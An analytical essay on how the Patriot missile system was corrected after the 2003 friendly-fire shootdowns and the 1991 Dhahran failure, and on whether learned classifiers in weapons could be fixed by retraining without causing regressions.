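# Correcting Automated Weapons After Failures: Software Patches and the Retraining of Learned Models

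## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the question they raise

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. The Army fielded it in 1984 to defend against aircraft, and later upgrades let it engage ballistic missiles. In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Military writers call such friendly-fire shootdowns fratricide. Afterwards the Army changed Patriot's software, firing rules and crew training.

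Those corrections applied to software that engineers had written by hand. Weapons designers now increasingly use neural networks for the same task of identifying objects, and a network's behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples. If a weapon that used such a network destroyed a friendly aircraft, could its makers correct it as the Army corrected Patriot, or would the correction break something that used to work? The 2003 cases are a good place to start because several investigations examined them, although the most detailed reports remain classified.

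### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van in which a small crew watches the sky on screens. Several batteries answer to a battalion command post. When the radar picks up an object, the computer opens a track, a running record of that object's position, speed and course. The computer then classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other kind of object. Anti-radiation missiles matter a great deal to the crew because they home in on radar emissions and so threaten the battery itself.

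The next step is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery transmits a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. In Patriot, IFF also affected the classification. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of a Royal Air Force inquiry, the lack of an IFF reply was one of the characteristics by which Patriot identified hostile missiles. A broken transponder therefore both removed a safeguard and added to the evidence that the aircraft was a hostile missile.

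The crew sees the result as a friend, foe or unknown icon on a digital map, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* (April 2003). The soldiers are supposed to add what they know from other sources, apply the rules of engagement and decide whether the object is a valid target. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can abort the interceptor in flight in both modes.

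John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of experience with systems like Patriot. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that a contractor's engineer told him the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a very high risk of error because it would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where misidentification is much more likely, and its automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence the engagement. The Army's early guidance was to leave that mode off. Crews began to rely on it in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for a person to control each step.

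This way of operating was poorly suited to Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for each engagement. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, it estimated that there were millions of occasions when a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft. Even at one serious error per million observations, a war of that size would produce a few errors.

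### The Tornado

The Tornado, number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Britain, so sources give both dates), the pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 17,900 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The track met all the classification criteria, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

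The RAF's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, one of which was in the software. Engineers had based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft's path changed.

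The other factors arose in different parts of the operation. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a narrow view of the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The battery could send Mode 4 IFF queries, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a kind of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Crews had trained on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms.

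US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a shorter account. Its officials said that the failed transponder caused the misidentification and that the crew had followed its procedures, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two accounts are compatible but suggest different repairs. A new transponder warning would have helped the Tornado, but the same broad criteria would still have applied to the next aircraft whose transponder failed.

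It is also uncertain how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board said about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's attention to human factors in the system, gives a figure of less than ten seconds. Neither source defines the interval, so the two figures may measure different things. A minute might be long enough to call a neighbouring battery, but ten seconds almost certainly would not be.

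### The F/A-18

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the account that Central Command released twenty months later. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified the command post, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that it and the unit it was defending were under attack. Each report made the other operators more confident. The command post ordered two launches, and the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

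The sources differ on that point. The Defense Science Board wrote that the system classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile, and Hawley's 2007 review also says it was "misclassified". The Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) repeated that version. On this account, the jet was the only object in the sky, and the system mislabeled it.

Hawley's 2017 account is different. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by colliding with it. The seeker found no ballistic missile at the expected place, but it found the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it was engaging an aircraft.

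*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, gives an account that falls between the two. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". In this account, the echoes came from a real jet, but the missile trajectory was an artefact. This would also explain why two batteries agreed. If their radars were interfering with each other, the second report did not independently confirm the first.

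The public evidence does not settle the matter. The Defense Science Board's task force received an additional briefing on the F/A-18 in March 2004 but still concluded that, for the friendly-fire incidents in general, there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. Its full report is classified. "Misclassified" may also be a loose term for any case where the screen shows a missile and the interceptor hits a plane.

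Anyone who has to correct the system, though, needs to know whether the track or the label was wrong. If the radar followed the jet accurately but the computer mislabeled it, the fault lies in the classification criteria, and engineers can look for a feature, such as speed, that separates jets from ballistic missiles more reliably. If the track was false but had the shape of a missile's trajectory, the classification step worked correctly on bad data, and tightening the criteria to reject that track might make them reject real missiles too. The fix is then to change how the radars share frequencies and filter echoes, or to require confirmation from a different kind of sensor before launch.

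Engineers could make the same mistake when retraining a neural network after an accident. If they added the recorded track to the training examples with the label "aircraft", they would teach the network that some objects with a missile's trajectory are aircraft. That would be false if the trajectory was an artefact, and the system could then fail to intercept a real missile.

Accounts also differ on how the launch happened, and the fault may lie in how people operated the system rather than in the label or the track. By Hawley's account, commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so that they could take a second look before anything fired. When the missile track appeared, the tactical director at the command post ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic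 mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. Kelsey Atherton's Brookings article, *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, relies instead on a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation without examining the information independently. If Hawley is right, a hasty change to procedure, not software, made after the first shootdown helped cause the second.

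### Written rules and fitted weights

A hand-written rule is a condition that an engineer has spelled out. In an invented example (Patriot's actual criteria are not public), a rule labels a track an anti-radiation missile if it approaches faster than a set speed, descends more steeply than a set angle and gives no IFF reply. Anyone with access to the code can read the rule and check which of its conditions a recorded track met.

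A learned classifier contains no such sentence. In a neural network, the measurements of a track enter as numbers, pass through layers of simple arithmetic and come out as a score for each possible label. At each layer, the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, and a large network can have many millions of them. Engineers collect labeled examples, and a training program sets the weights by comparing the network's answers with the labels and making small adjustments to reduce the error. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) notes that developers commonly split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This test shows how the model handles situations like those in the data, but it gives much less information about situations that nobody collected.

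A toy classifier with two weights shows how correcting one error can cause another. It takes a track's speed and steepness of descent, each on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each by its weight, adds the results and classifies the object as a missile if the total exceeds 1. Both weights start at 1, so a friendly aircraft with speed 0.6 and steepness 0.5 scores 1.1, and the classifier wrongly labels it a missile. Retraining lowers the weight on steepness to 0.7, which reduces the aircraft's score to 0.95 and corrects the error. But a real missile with speed 0.4 and steepness 0.8, which used to score 1.2, now scores 0.96, so the classifier misses it. This new error is a regression, meaning a case that the system handled correctly before a change and handles wrongly after it.

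Changing a hand-written rule can also cause new errors. If an engineer raises the minimum angle of descent in the invented rule to exclude a landing Tornado, the rule will also exclude any real missile that dives at an angle between the old limit and the new one. But the engineer can identify that range of angles in advance and check whether any known missile dives within it. For a model with two weights, an engineer could do much the same on paper. With millions of weights, all contributing to every label, no comparable check is possible, and experiments are needed to find out how often retraining causes regressions.

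A classifier whose weights stay fixed gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between computers. The old software is often called deterministic and the new software nondeterministic, but this contrast is misleading for classifiers. Randomness enters mainly with systems that generate text or plans. A fixed classifier does lack a readable reason for its output.

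### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that nobody could correct a learned weapon as the Army corrected Patriot comes down to four premises:

1. **Traceability.** Engineers can trace a fault in hand-written logic to a particular rule.
2. **Locality.** They can change that rule without altering the system's behaviour elsewhere.
3. **Checkability.** They can check that the change does what they intended.
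4. **Contrast.** None of this holds for a learned classifier.

This is a reconstruction. People in the debate over autonomous weapons assert parts of it, usually while arguing for some other conclusion, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one of them.

The clearest advocate of traceability is Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In an April 2026 paper, ARI argued that Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based combat system, run on deterministic if-then code, in which "a given input produces a given output, and engineers can trace why." ARI wanted Congress to guarantee people a minimum time to decide before an autonomous weapon fires, so it did not need to show that patches are safe. The 2003 record partly supports its claim about traceability. The RAF board traced the Tornado's misclassification to a set of overly broad criteria. For the F/A-18,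 the published accounts disagree about which part of the system failed, and readable code is of limited help when investigators lack the data that went into it.

The assumptions of locality and checkability mostly go unstated. The RAF board wanted tighter criteria, which assumes that they could be tightened safely, but its published summary has no estimate of how many real anti-radiation missiles the tighter criteria would miss. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to endorsing checkability. It argues that weapons using modern AI are harder to validate in peacetime than conventional ones, which implies that validating conventional weapons is at least manageable. Patriot's history suggests some caution. Hawley's 2007 review records that operational tests, in which ordinary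 crews use a system under conditions meant to resemble combat, had revealed the misclassification problem before the war. But software upgrades did not fully address it, and the Army assumed that operators would make up the difference without ever testing whether they could.

Many writers support the contrast with learned systems, but they mean different things by it. Colijn and Podar, writing for the youth campaign group Encode Justice, call autonomous weapons black boxes and deny that testing makes them predictable. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, warns of failure modes that stay hidden until real-world testing exposes them, though her complaint about uncontrolled randomness concerns generative and agentic AI more than classifiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues come closer to addressing correction, pointing out that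 repeatedly tuning a model for one setting can make it worse in others, including ones it was trained on.

The closest finding comes from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who found that patches for security weaknesses in machine-learning systems often fix them only partly and carry significant costs or a loss of performance. They were writing about attacks on these systems, not about weapons that misidentify aircraft. "Often only partly" is also much weaker than "never", which is roughly what the fourth premise needs.

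Other writers see more continuity between older software and AI. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, draws his qualitative line between weapons that need a person's approval for each engagement and weapons that do not. He argues that systems become less predictable as they grow more complex, because their possible interactions become too numerous to verify. By that measure, a large hand-written program and a neural network differ in degree. Ding accepts that AI differs from older software in many ways but holds that lessons from the older systems can still apply directly. Hawley is impatient with the idea that "that old stuff doesn't apply". He calls Patriot's engagement algorithms brittle, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count the same fault among the special risks of AI.

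Hawley makes a strong point about how these systems fail, but it is less clear that the point applies to how people fix them. Two systems can be equally brittle even though only one lets an engineer find the faulty condition, change it and list the situations the change will affect.

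## What was changed after the 2003 shootdowns

The Army and its allies tried new code after the shootdowns. Commanders also limited what Patriot could do by itself, took the authority to fire away from its crews, and changed how those crews trained and communicated.

These corrections act at different points between the radar echo and the launch. A change to the decision logic alters how the computer labels a track from its measurements, so the same track may receive a different label afterwards. A restriction on the mode of operation limits what the system may do without a person once it has labeled the track, but doesn't change the label. A change to the rules of engagement alters who may order fire and when, and can take effect by radio message without new software. Changes to training, communications and command affect what people know and whom they can ask when they decide whether to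 fire.

In the Tornado shootdown, new logic might have kept the missile symbol off the screen. A mode restriction to stop the computer from launching by itself would have made little difference because, according to the RAF board, the crew chose to fire. A stricter rule of engagement would have made the crew ask someone else first. Better communications would have left the crew free to fire but shown it more of the surrounding air traffic. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, the Tornado was one of a pair, and the other jet's IFF was working. A crew with the full air picture might have noticed that.

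Only a logic change would require anyone to alter the weights of a learned model. The other kinds of correction act outside it.

### Tighter criteria

The RAF board thought that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter. FlightGlobal (2004) quoted a senior RAF source as calling Patriot's targeting "so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria." But the board had no power to change an American system. The Ministry of Defence published five of the board's 12 recommendations, which deal with the Tornado's IFF, airspace planning and the sharing of lessons. The one most relevant to Patriot's software is a request that British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

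In a 2013 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy attributed the breadth of the criteria to the Army's worldwide deployment of Patriot. Criteria that match every anti-radiation missile a unit might meet will also match some aircraft.

Tightening a classification rule can reduce false alarms but make the rule miss real missiles, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rule labels an approaching track an anti-radiation missile if it gives no IFF reply and descends more steeply than 5 degrees. There are ten types of anti-radiation missile, and the rule catches them all because they all dive more steeply than that. During a campaign, 200 friendly aircraft with dead transponders approach the battery, and the rule labels 30 of them as missiles because they descend at more than 5 degrees. Engineers then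 raise the limit to 12 degrees. The rule now mislabels only four of the aircraft, but it also misses three of the ten missile types, which dive at angles between 5 and 12 degrees.

Some aircraft and some missiles descend at the same angles, so no limit will separate them completely as long as the rule considers only IFF and angle. This is true even though nothing in the example is random and anyone can read the rule. Engineers could add another measurement, such as speed, if it distinguishes the two groups better. They could also use local knowledge. If Iraq owned none of the three shallow-diving types, the 12-degree rule would spare 26 aircraft without also sparing any Iraqi missiles, which is essentially the RAF board's argument.

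That argument depends on good intelligence and has to be made again for each deployment. If Iraq had secretly bought one of the three types, or if the battery moved to another country and kept its Iraqi settings, the tighter rule would miss missiles that the old one caught. The Cove recommends matching the criteria to the known threat in Australia's own new air defence system, which it says requires constant monitoring and refinement.

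It also requires people who understand the settings. In the U.S. Army's information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), air defence staff recorded that general knowledge of Patriot's initialization data, the values a unit loads when it sets up the system, was "minimal", as was knowledge of how those data affected the air battle. The public record does not show whether the anti-radiation missile criteria were among these values. If they were, tightening the criteria might have required only new values, but someone in the unit would have had to know which ones mattered.

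In the press statement *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, U.S. Army officials credited new software with better "identification, classification and correlation of airborne objects." Correlation means working out which tracks from different radars belong to the same object, so this improvement may be relevant to the F/A-18 shootdown, in which several radars were following the aircraft. The Army did not release the code or the old and new criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how the logic changed. Engineers may have narrowed the criteria as the RAF board wanted, added a measurement or done something else.

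The main software release after the shootdowns was Post-Deployment Build 6, or PDB-6. According to Hawley's 2007 review, its developers meant it to address many of the deficiencies that had surfaced in Iraq and were generally thought to have contributed to the shootdowns. He describes the fixes as wide-ranging but does not list them. Similar errors still appeared when soldiers tested the new build.

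Even with access to the code, engineers would have had trouble showing that they had fixed the fault behind the F/A-18 shootdown. To show that new software would have handled the F/A-18 correctly, they would want to replay the original radar data through it, or at least recreate the conditions that produced the false track. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a Dallas television reporter who spent time with the Patriot battalion involved, describes seeing false missile tracks on its screens in Kuwait before the invasion. A trainer from Raytheon, the manufacturer, told the soldiers that he could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice, and none of the battalion's electronic data recorders worked on the night of the shootdown. Without a recording or a way to recreate the conditions, engineers could argue from the code that the fault was gone but could not demonstrate it.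 Riggs's anonymous sources said that false tracks were still appearing months after the war in exercises at Fort Bliss, the Army's air defence base in Texas.

The Army also had earlier chances to correct the logic, since pre-war tests had exposed misclassification that upgrades did not fully address. Hawley adds that developers kept pursuing technical solutions, including more artificial intelligence, while operator training and unit procedures never incorporated the known errors. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. An incomplete fix is more dangerous when its users think it is complete, because they stop making the checks that would catch the remaining errors.

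### The launchers on standby

Writing and testing new software takes months or years, but commanders in the field had only days to respond after the loss of the Tornado. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they used the launchers' existing standby setting.

The mode and the launcher status were separate settings, and the effect of each depended on the other:

| Mode | Launchers | What happens when a missile track appears |
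|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Ready | The system fires unless someone stops it |
| Automatic | Standby | Nothing fires until a launcher returns to ready; then the system fires unless someone stops it |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | The system waits for an operator to authorise the launch |
| Semi-automatic | Standby | Someone must ready a launcher, and an operator must then authorise the launch |

On 2 April the tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order set off the launch. In semi-automatic mode it would have been a sensible precaution, since the system would still have needed permission to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what that meant.

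Under the standby practice, crews used the launcher setting to prevent firing, but they also still used it to prepare for action. An order to get ready was therefore also an order to fire, even if the person giving it only meant for the crew to prepare. The director gave this order believing that he could still decide afterward whether to fire.

The standby practice can't be called the sole cause of the shootdown, because the same false track would also have led to a launch, probably sooner, if the launchers had been at ready all along and nobody had stopped it. The practice gave the crews a few seconds for a second look, but it also created a new way to fire by mistake, which nobody seems to have trained them to recognise.

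Riggs, writing 13 years before Hawley's account, described a very similar sequence based on his own sources. An officer at the command post ordered the battery to bring its launchers up, which in effect "cocked the gun" for an automated launch of two missiles. According to the Central Command summary that The Washington Post covered, the command post simply ordered the launch. This may be a shortened account of the same event, or it may mean that someone intended to fire.

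It is also unclear when standby became standard practice. In the Armed Forces Journal in 2011, Hawley wrote that some units adopted it after the "fratricides", in the plural. If it began only after the F/A-18 was shot down, it cannot have contributed to that loss. His 2017 account explicitly places the practice between the two shootdowns. Riggs's version fits the 2017 account better, because in it the launchers were not yet ready when the track appeared. The 2017 sequence is probably right, though a log of the launchers' settings would be much better evidence than either man's recollections or sources.

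Investigators disagreed about whom to blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after the missile was launched. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight. Central Command eventually decided against any discipline. The disagreement also matters for the correction, because punishing one director for a bad decision would not help the next one who gave the same ambiguous order.

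The Army later added a feature to the system called Weapon Safe. Hawley's 2011 article explains that it requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. He writes that it had the same operational effect as standby "but without the downside". He does not say what the downside was, but the order of 2 April is an obvious candidate. With Weapon Safe, crews can prepare their launchers without giving permission to fire. Although engineers had to alter the software to add it, Weapon Safe is still a restriction on the mode of operation, because it does not change how Patriot labels tracks.

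Meanwhile, after the F/A-18 was lost, commanders had taken the simpler step of barring Patriot crews from using fully automatic launcher modes, according to an article on the website Trench Art about a clash between an F-16 and a Patriot battery. The article relies largely on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. The ban removes the dangerous combination altogether, but it also gives up the speed that had led crews to use automatic mode.

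Asking an operator to consent helps only if the operator has time to check the data. Riggs's sources described a battery about 100 miles south of the one that fired. Its screens showed the other F/A-18, the leader of the pair, first as an unknown object and then as an enemy missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time than the forward crew and waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. The forward battery could have called up the same kind of data, which would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but its interceptors launched before anyone could look.

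### Who could order fire

Before the F/A-18 shootdown, Patriot units had considerable freedom to fire. Riggs reported that the battalion he accompanied could launch without approval from higher command, and that he saw no change in its rules of engagement despite the false tracks. The battery that destroyed the Tornado could fire in self-defence even though it lacked most of its communications equipment. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that the rules had not been robust enough to stop Patriot from classifying a friendly aircraft without working IFF as an anti-radiation missile.

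Rules of engagement tell the crew what it may do about an object once it has been classified, so a crew can follow a sensible rule and still fire on a misclassified aircraft. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot had no air defence role in the war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Even a complete ban on shooting at aircraft would not have saved either jet, because the crews thought they were shooting at missiles. To prevent such cases, a rule has to restrict fire at objects that appear to be missiles, which also restricts the defence against real ones. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, accepted that tradeoff. He told the Los Angeles Times in April 2003 that if crews could not tell a missile from an airplane, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement."

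In the theatre, Patriot units came under the operational control of the Air Force. According to Hawley's 2017 account, the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire after the second shootdown, even in self-defence, and crews then needed its specific authorisation for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that to be practical, and Hawley judges that the decision took Patriot "out of the fight".

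Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it launched nothing after the restriction took effect, so this is little evidence either way about whether the restriction was a good one. Its drawback didn't show either because, luckily, there were no further ballistic missiles to intercept. If one had arrived, the crew might have watched a correctly classified missile come down while they waited for permission to fire. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017, so what looked like an emergency measure had lasted nearly 14 years.

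Distrust of the system also kept crews from firing. On the day after the F/A-18 was lost, according to Riggs's sources, the same forward battery saw 15 ballistic missile tracks at once and could not reach its command post. It had authority to shoot in that situation, which suggests that the Air Force's order had not yet taken effect or allowed an exception. The officers did not fire because they no longer believed their screens. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, but if even one had been a missile, the officers' distrust could have led to deaths.

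The Cove suggests a less drastic rule that would match a battery's freedom to fire to its access to information, so that an isolated unit operates under tighter rules than one with a full picture of the airspace. Under this rule, the battery that shot down the Tornado would have had less freedom to fire than others until its equipment arrived. The suggestion seems sensible, although an isolated battery is also least able to ask for permission when a real missile approaches.

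Another option is to identify aircraft by where and how they fly. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes a briefing in which the Army's lessons-learned centre judged that electronic identification had shown "low reliability" and urged "procedural methods" instead. The Defense Science Board likewise wanted safe return corridors. It also wanted a repair to the encrypted Mode 4 IFF, which was already known to perform poorly in training exercises.

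The Tornado shootdown shows a limit of procedural identification, because the jet's crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to Ali Al Salem. The RAF board found that the planners of those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were, and that the jet might otherwise have taken a different route. A corridor helps only if the pilot flies in it and the Patriot crew knows where it is and gives it more weight than the symbol on the screen.

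The British also made changes to the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for a live IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning that would work in all failure modes. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would fit its whole Tornado GR4 fleet with a new IFF system by mid-2007, including 40 aircraft in 2004. These measures made a missing IFF reply less likely, but they did not protect an aircraft with working IFF whose radar echoes helped create a false missile track.

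### Crews, radios and the command post

If the Air Force has to approve each shot, crews need a fast way to reach it. In a 2003 information paper, the Army called its shortage of long-range communications a major shortfall. It later announced in a press statement that battalion command posts would have satellite radio, with voice and data links to the headquarters that held the authority to identify and engage targets. A better link shortens the wait for approval, though approval is still required.

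The information paper also recorded that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not told one another about the anomalies they were seeing, which they could have done without new equipment. According to another internal Army document that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had experienced false missile tracks before the invasion, and wider sharing could have minimised the problem. A warning might have prompted crews to check an object's speed before readying the launchers, though it would not have removed the false tracks.

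The Army also reconsidered who should decide to fire. A Patriot battery's control van held two people at the screens, and the crew that shot down the Tornado was monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. Along with PDB-6, the Army tried out a Fire Coordination Center inside the battalion command post, which Hawley's 2007 review compares to the combat information centre on a Navy Aegis cruiser. If it worked, the centre would take over the decision to fire from the existing chain of battery van and command post. The larger team first had to show that it understood the situation better and could still decide in time, since more people with more information might identify an aircraft correctly but be too slow to stop a missile.

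The Army tested the centre together with the new software, so a better or worse result alone would not have shown which change was responsible. This problem is common after accidents because people want, with good reason, to fix everything at once.

Training changed less than the investigators wanted. The Army's board of inquiry had concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to a limited standard, and had criticised an emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley reported in 2017 that instructors had added situations like those of 2003 to the training and taught trainees how to question the computer's label for a target. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

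An attempt at deeper reform had already stalled. Hawley's team worked with the Air Defense School on a demonstration course with dedicated training equipment, expert instructors and repeated practice aimed at building expertise. The course went well, and Patriot units could then acquire the equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the new teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

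## Regressions in hand-written weapon software

Since 1991, engineers have traced at least one fatal fault in Patriot's hand-written software very precisely. But improvements to one part of the software have also upset other parts, and releases that did better against some threats have done worse against others. People who contrast Patriot with learned systems assume that engineers can trace a fault in hand-written code to a particular rule and change that rule without disturbing the rest. Patriot's history gives some support to the first assumption and counts against the second.

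### How a change spreads

Deterministic code gives the same output for the same input as long as nobody edits it. Determinism does not limit how many inputs will give different outputs after an edit.

Suppose a program checks each track against rules for anti-radiation missiles, then cruise missiles, then aircraft, and applies the first label that fits. Engineers tighten the anti-radiation missile rule so that a landing Tornado with a dead transponder no longer meets it. The track then passes to the cruise missile rule, which covers anything fast and low that gives no IFF reply, and the program labels the Tornado a cruise missile. The engineers did not change the cruise missile rule, but its flaw had been hidden because the anti-radiation missile rule caught those tracks first.

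Parts of a program also share data. If engineers smooth each track's recorded speed to stop the numbers on the operator's screen from jumping, they may weaken another routine that uses those jumps to recognise a manoeuvring aircraft. A radar computer also has to finish its calculations on time, so an extra check that always gives the right answer can still make another result late, perhaps only when there are many aircraft to track.

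Weapon makers usually release software changes in batches. PDB-6, the main Patriot release after the 2003 shootdowns, combined user-requested and already planned improvements with lessons from the Iraq war, according to DefenceTalk's *Full Range and Capability of Affordable Patriot Weapons System Demonstrated*. A release with 30 changes contains 435 pairs of changes that might interfere with each other.

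### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

When Patriot's radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be at the next look. It then processed echoes only from the range gate, a small region around that point. If the computer found the object there, it confirmed that the object was a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer threw away the echoes from the real missile.

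The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and on time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, the digits of 0.1 never end, just as those of one third never end in decimal. The computer could hold only 24 binary digits, so it stored a number that was slightly too small, and each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the total error was about 0.34 seconds.

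| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The times, the distances and the first two percentages come from GAO. The other two percentages follow from GAO's finding that the shift grew in proportion to running time. Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances assume a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives the Scud's speed as about 1,680 metres a second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres, still far too large for Patriot to track the missile.

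The clock error alone doesn't explain the failure, though. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. If the clock readings for both pulses are 0.34 seconds short, the error cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) why the error had not canceled. While adapting the software to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them.

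Suppose a battery has been running for exactly 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, when a radar pulse detects a Scud, and the next pulse follows one second later. If the computer uses the old conversion for both pulses, it records 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567 seconds. Both times are wrong, but the difference between them is one second to within about a millionth of a second. If the computer uses the new conversion for the later pulse only, it subtracts 359,999.6567 from 360,001 and gets 1.3433 seconds, so it searches for the Scud several hundred metres too far along its path.

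According to this account, the programmers made the result worse by making one number more accurate. Skeel did not say who had told him about the partly installed routine, and GAO did not mention it, although its staff examined the relevant programs. But Skeel's explanation is probably right, because GAO's does not explain why the errors failed to cancel.

Dhahran is less clearly a regression in the strict sense. The subtraction had worked until the change, but Patriot's original designers built it to hit aircraft and cruise missiles, and the older software might have missed this Scud for some other reason. Either way, the change was not local, because it altered one term of a subtraction whose accuracy depended on both terms having the same error.

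Engineers could trace the Patriot fault once they had the right data. They found the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, which GAO checked by working through the key calculations for longer running times. The data was harder to get, because Patriot had no built-in recorder and US commanders decided against external ones for fear that a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use external recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, learned from their recordings that the gate had moved by 20 percent after eight hours.

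The Army released corrected software five days later, on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime, crews could have prevented the problem by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times", but it did not say how long was too long. The office had not calculated the limit from the Israeli figures, although simple proportion gives 20 hours. Officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets.

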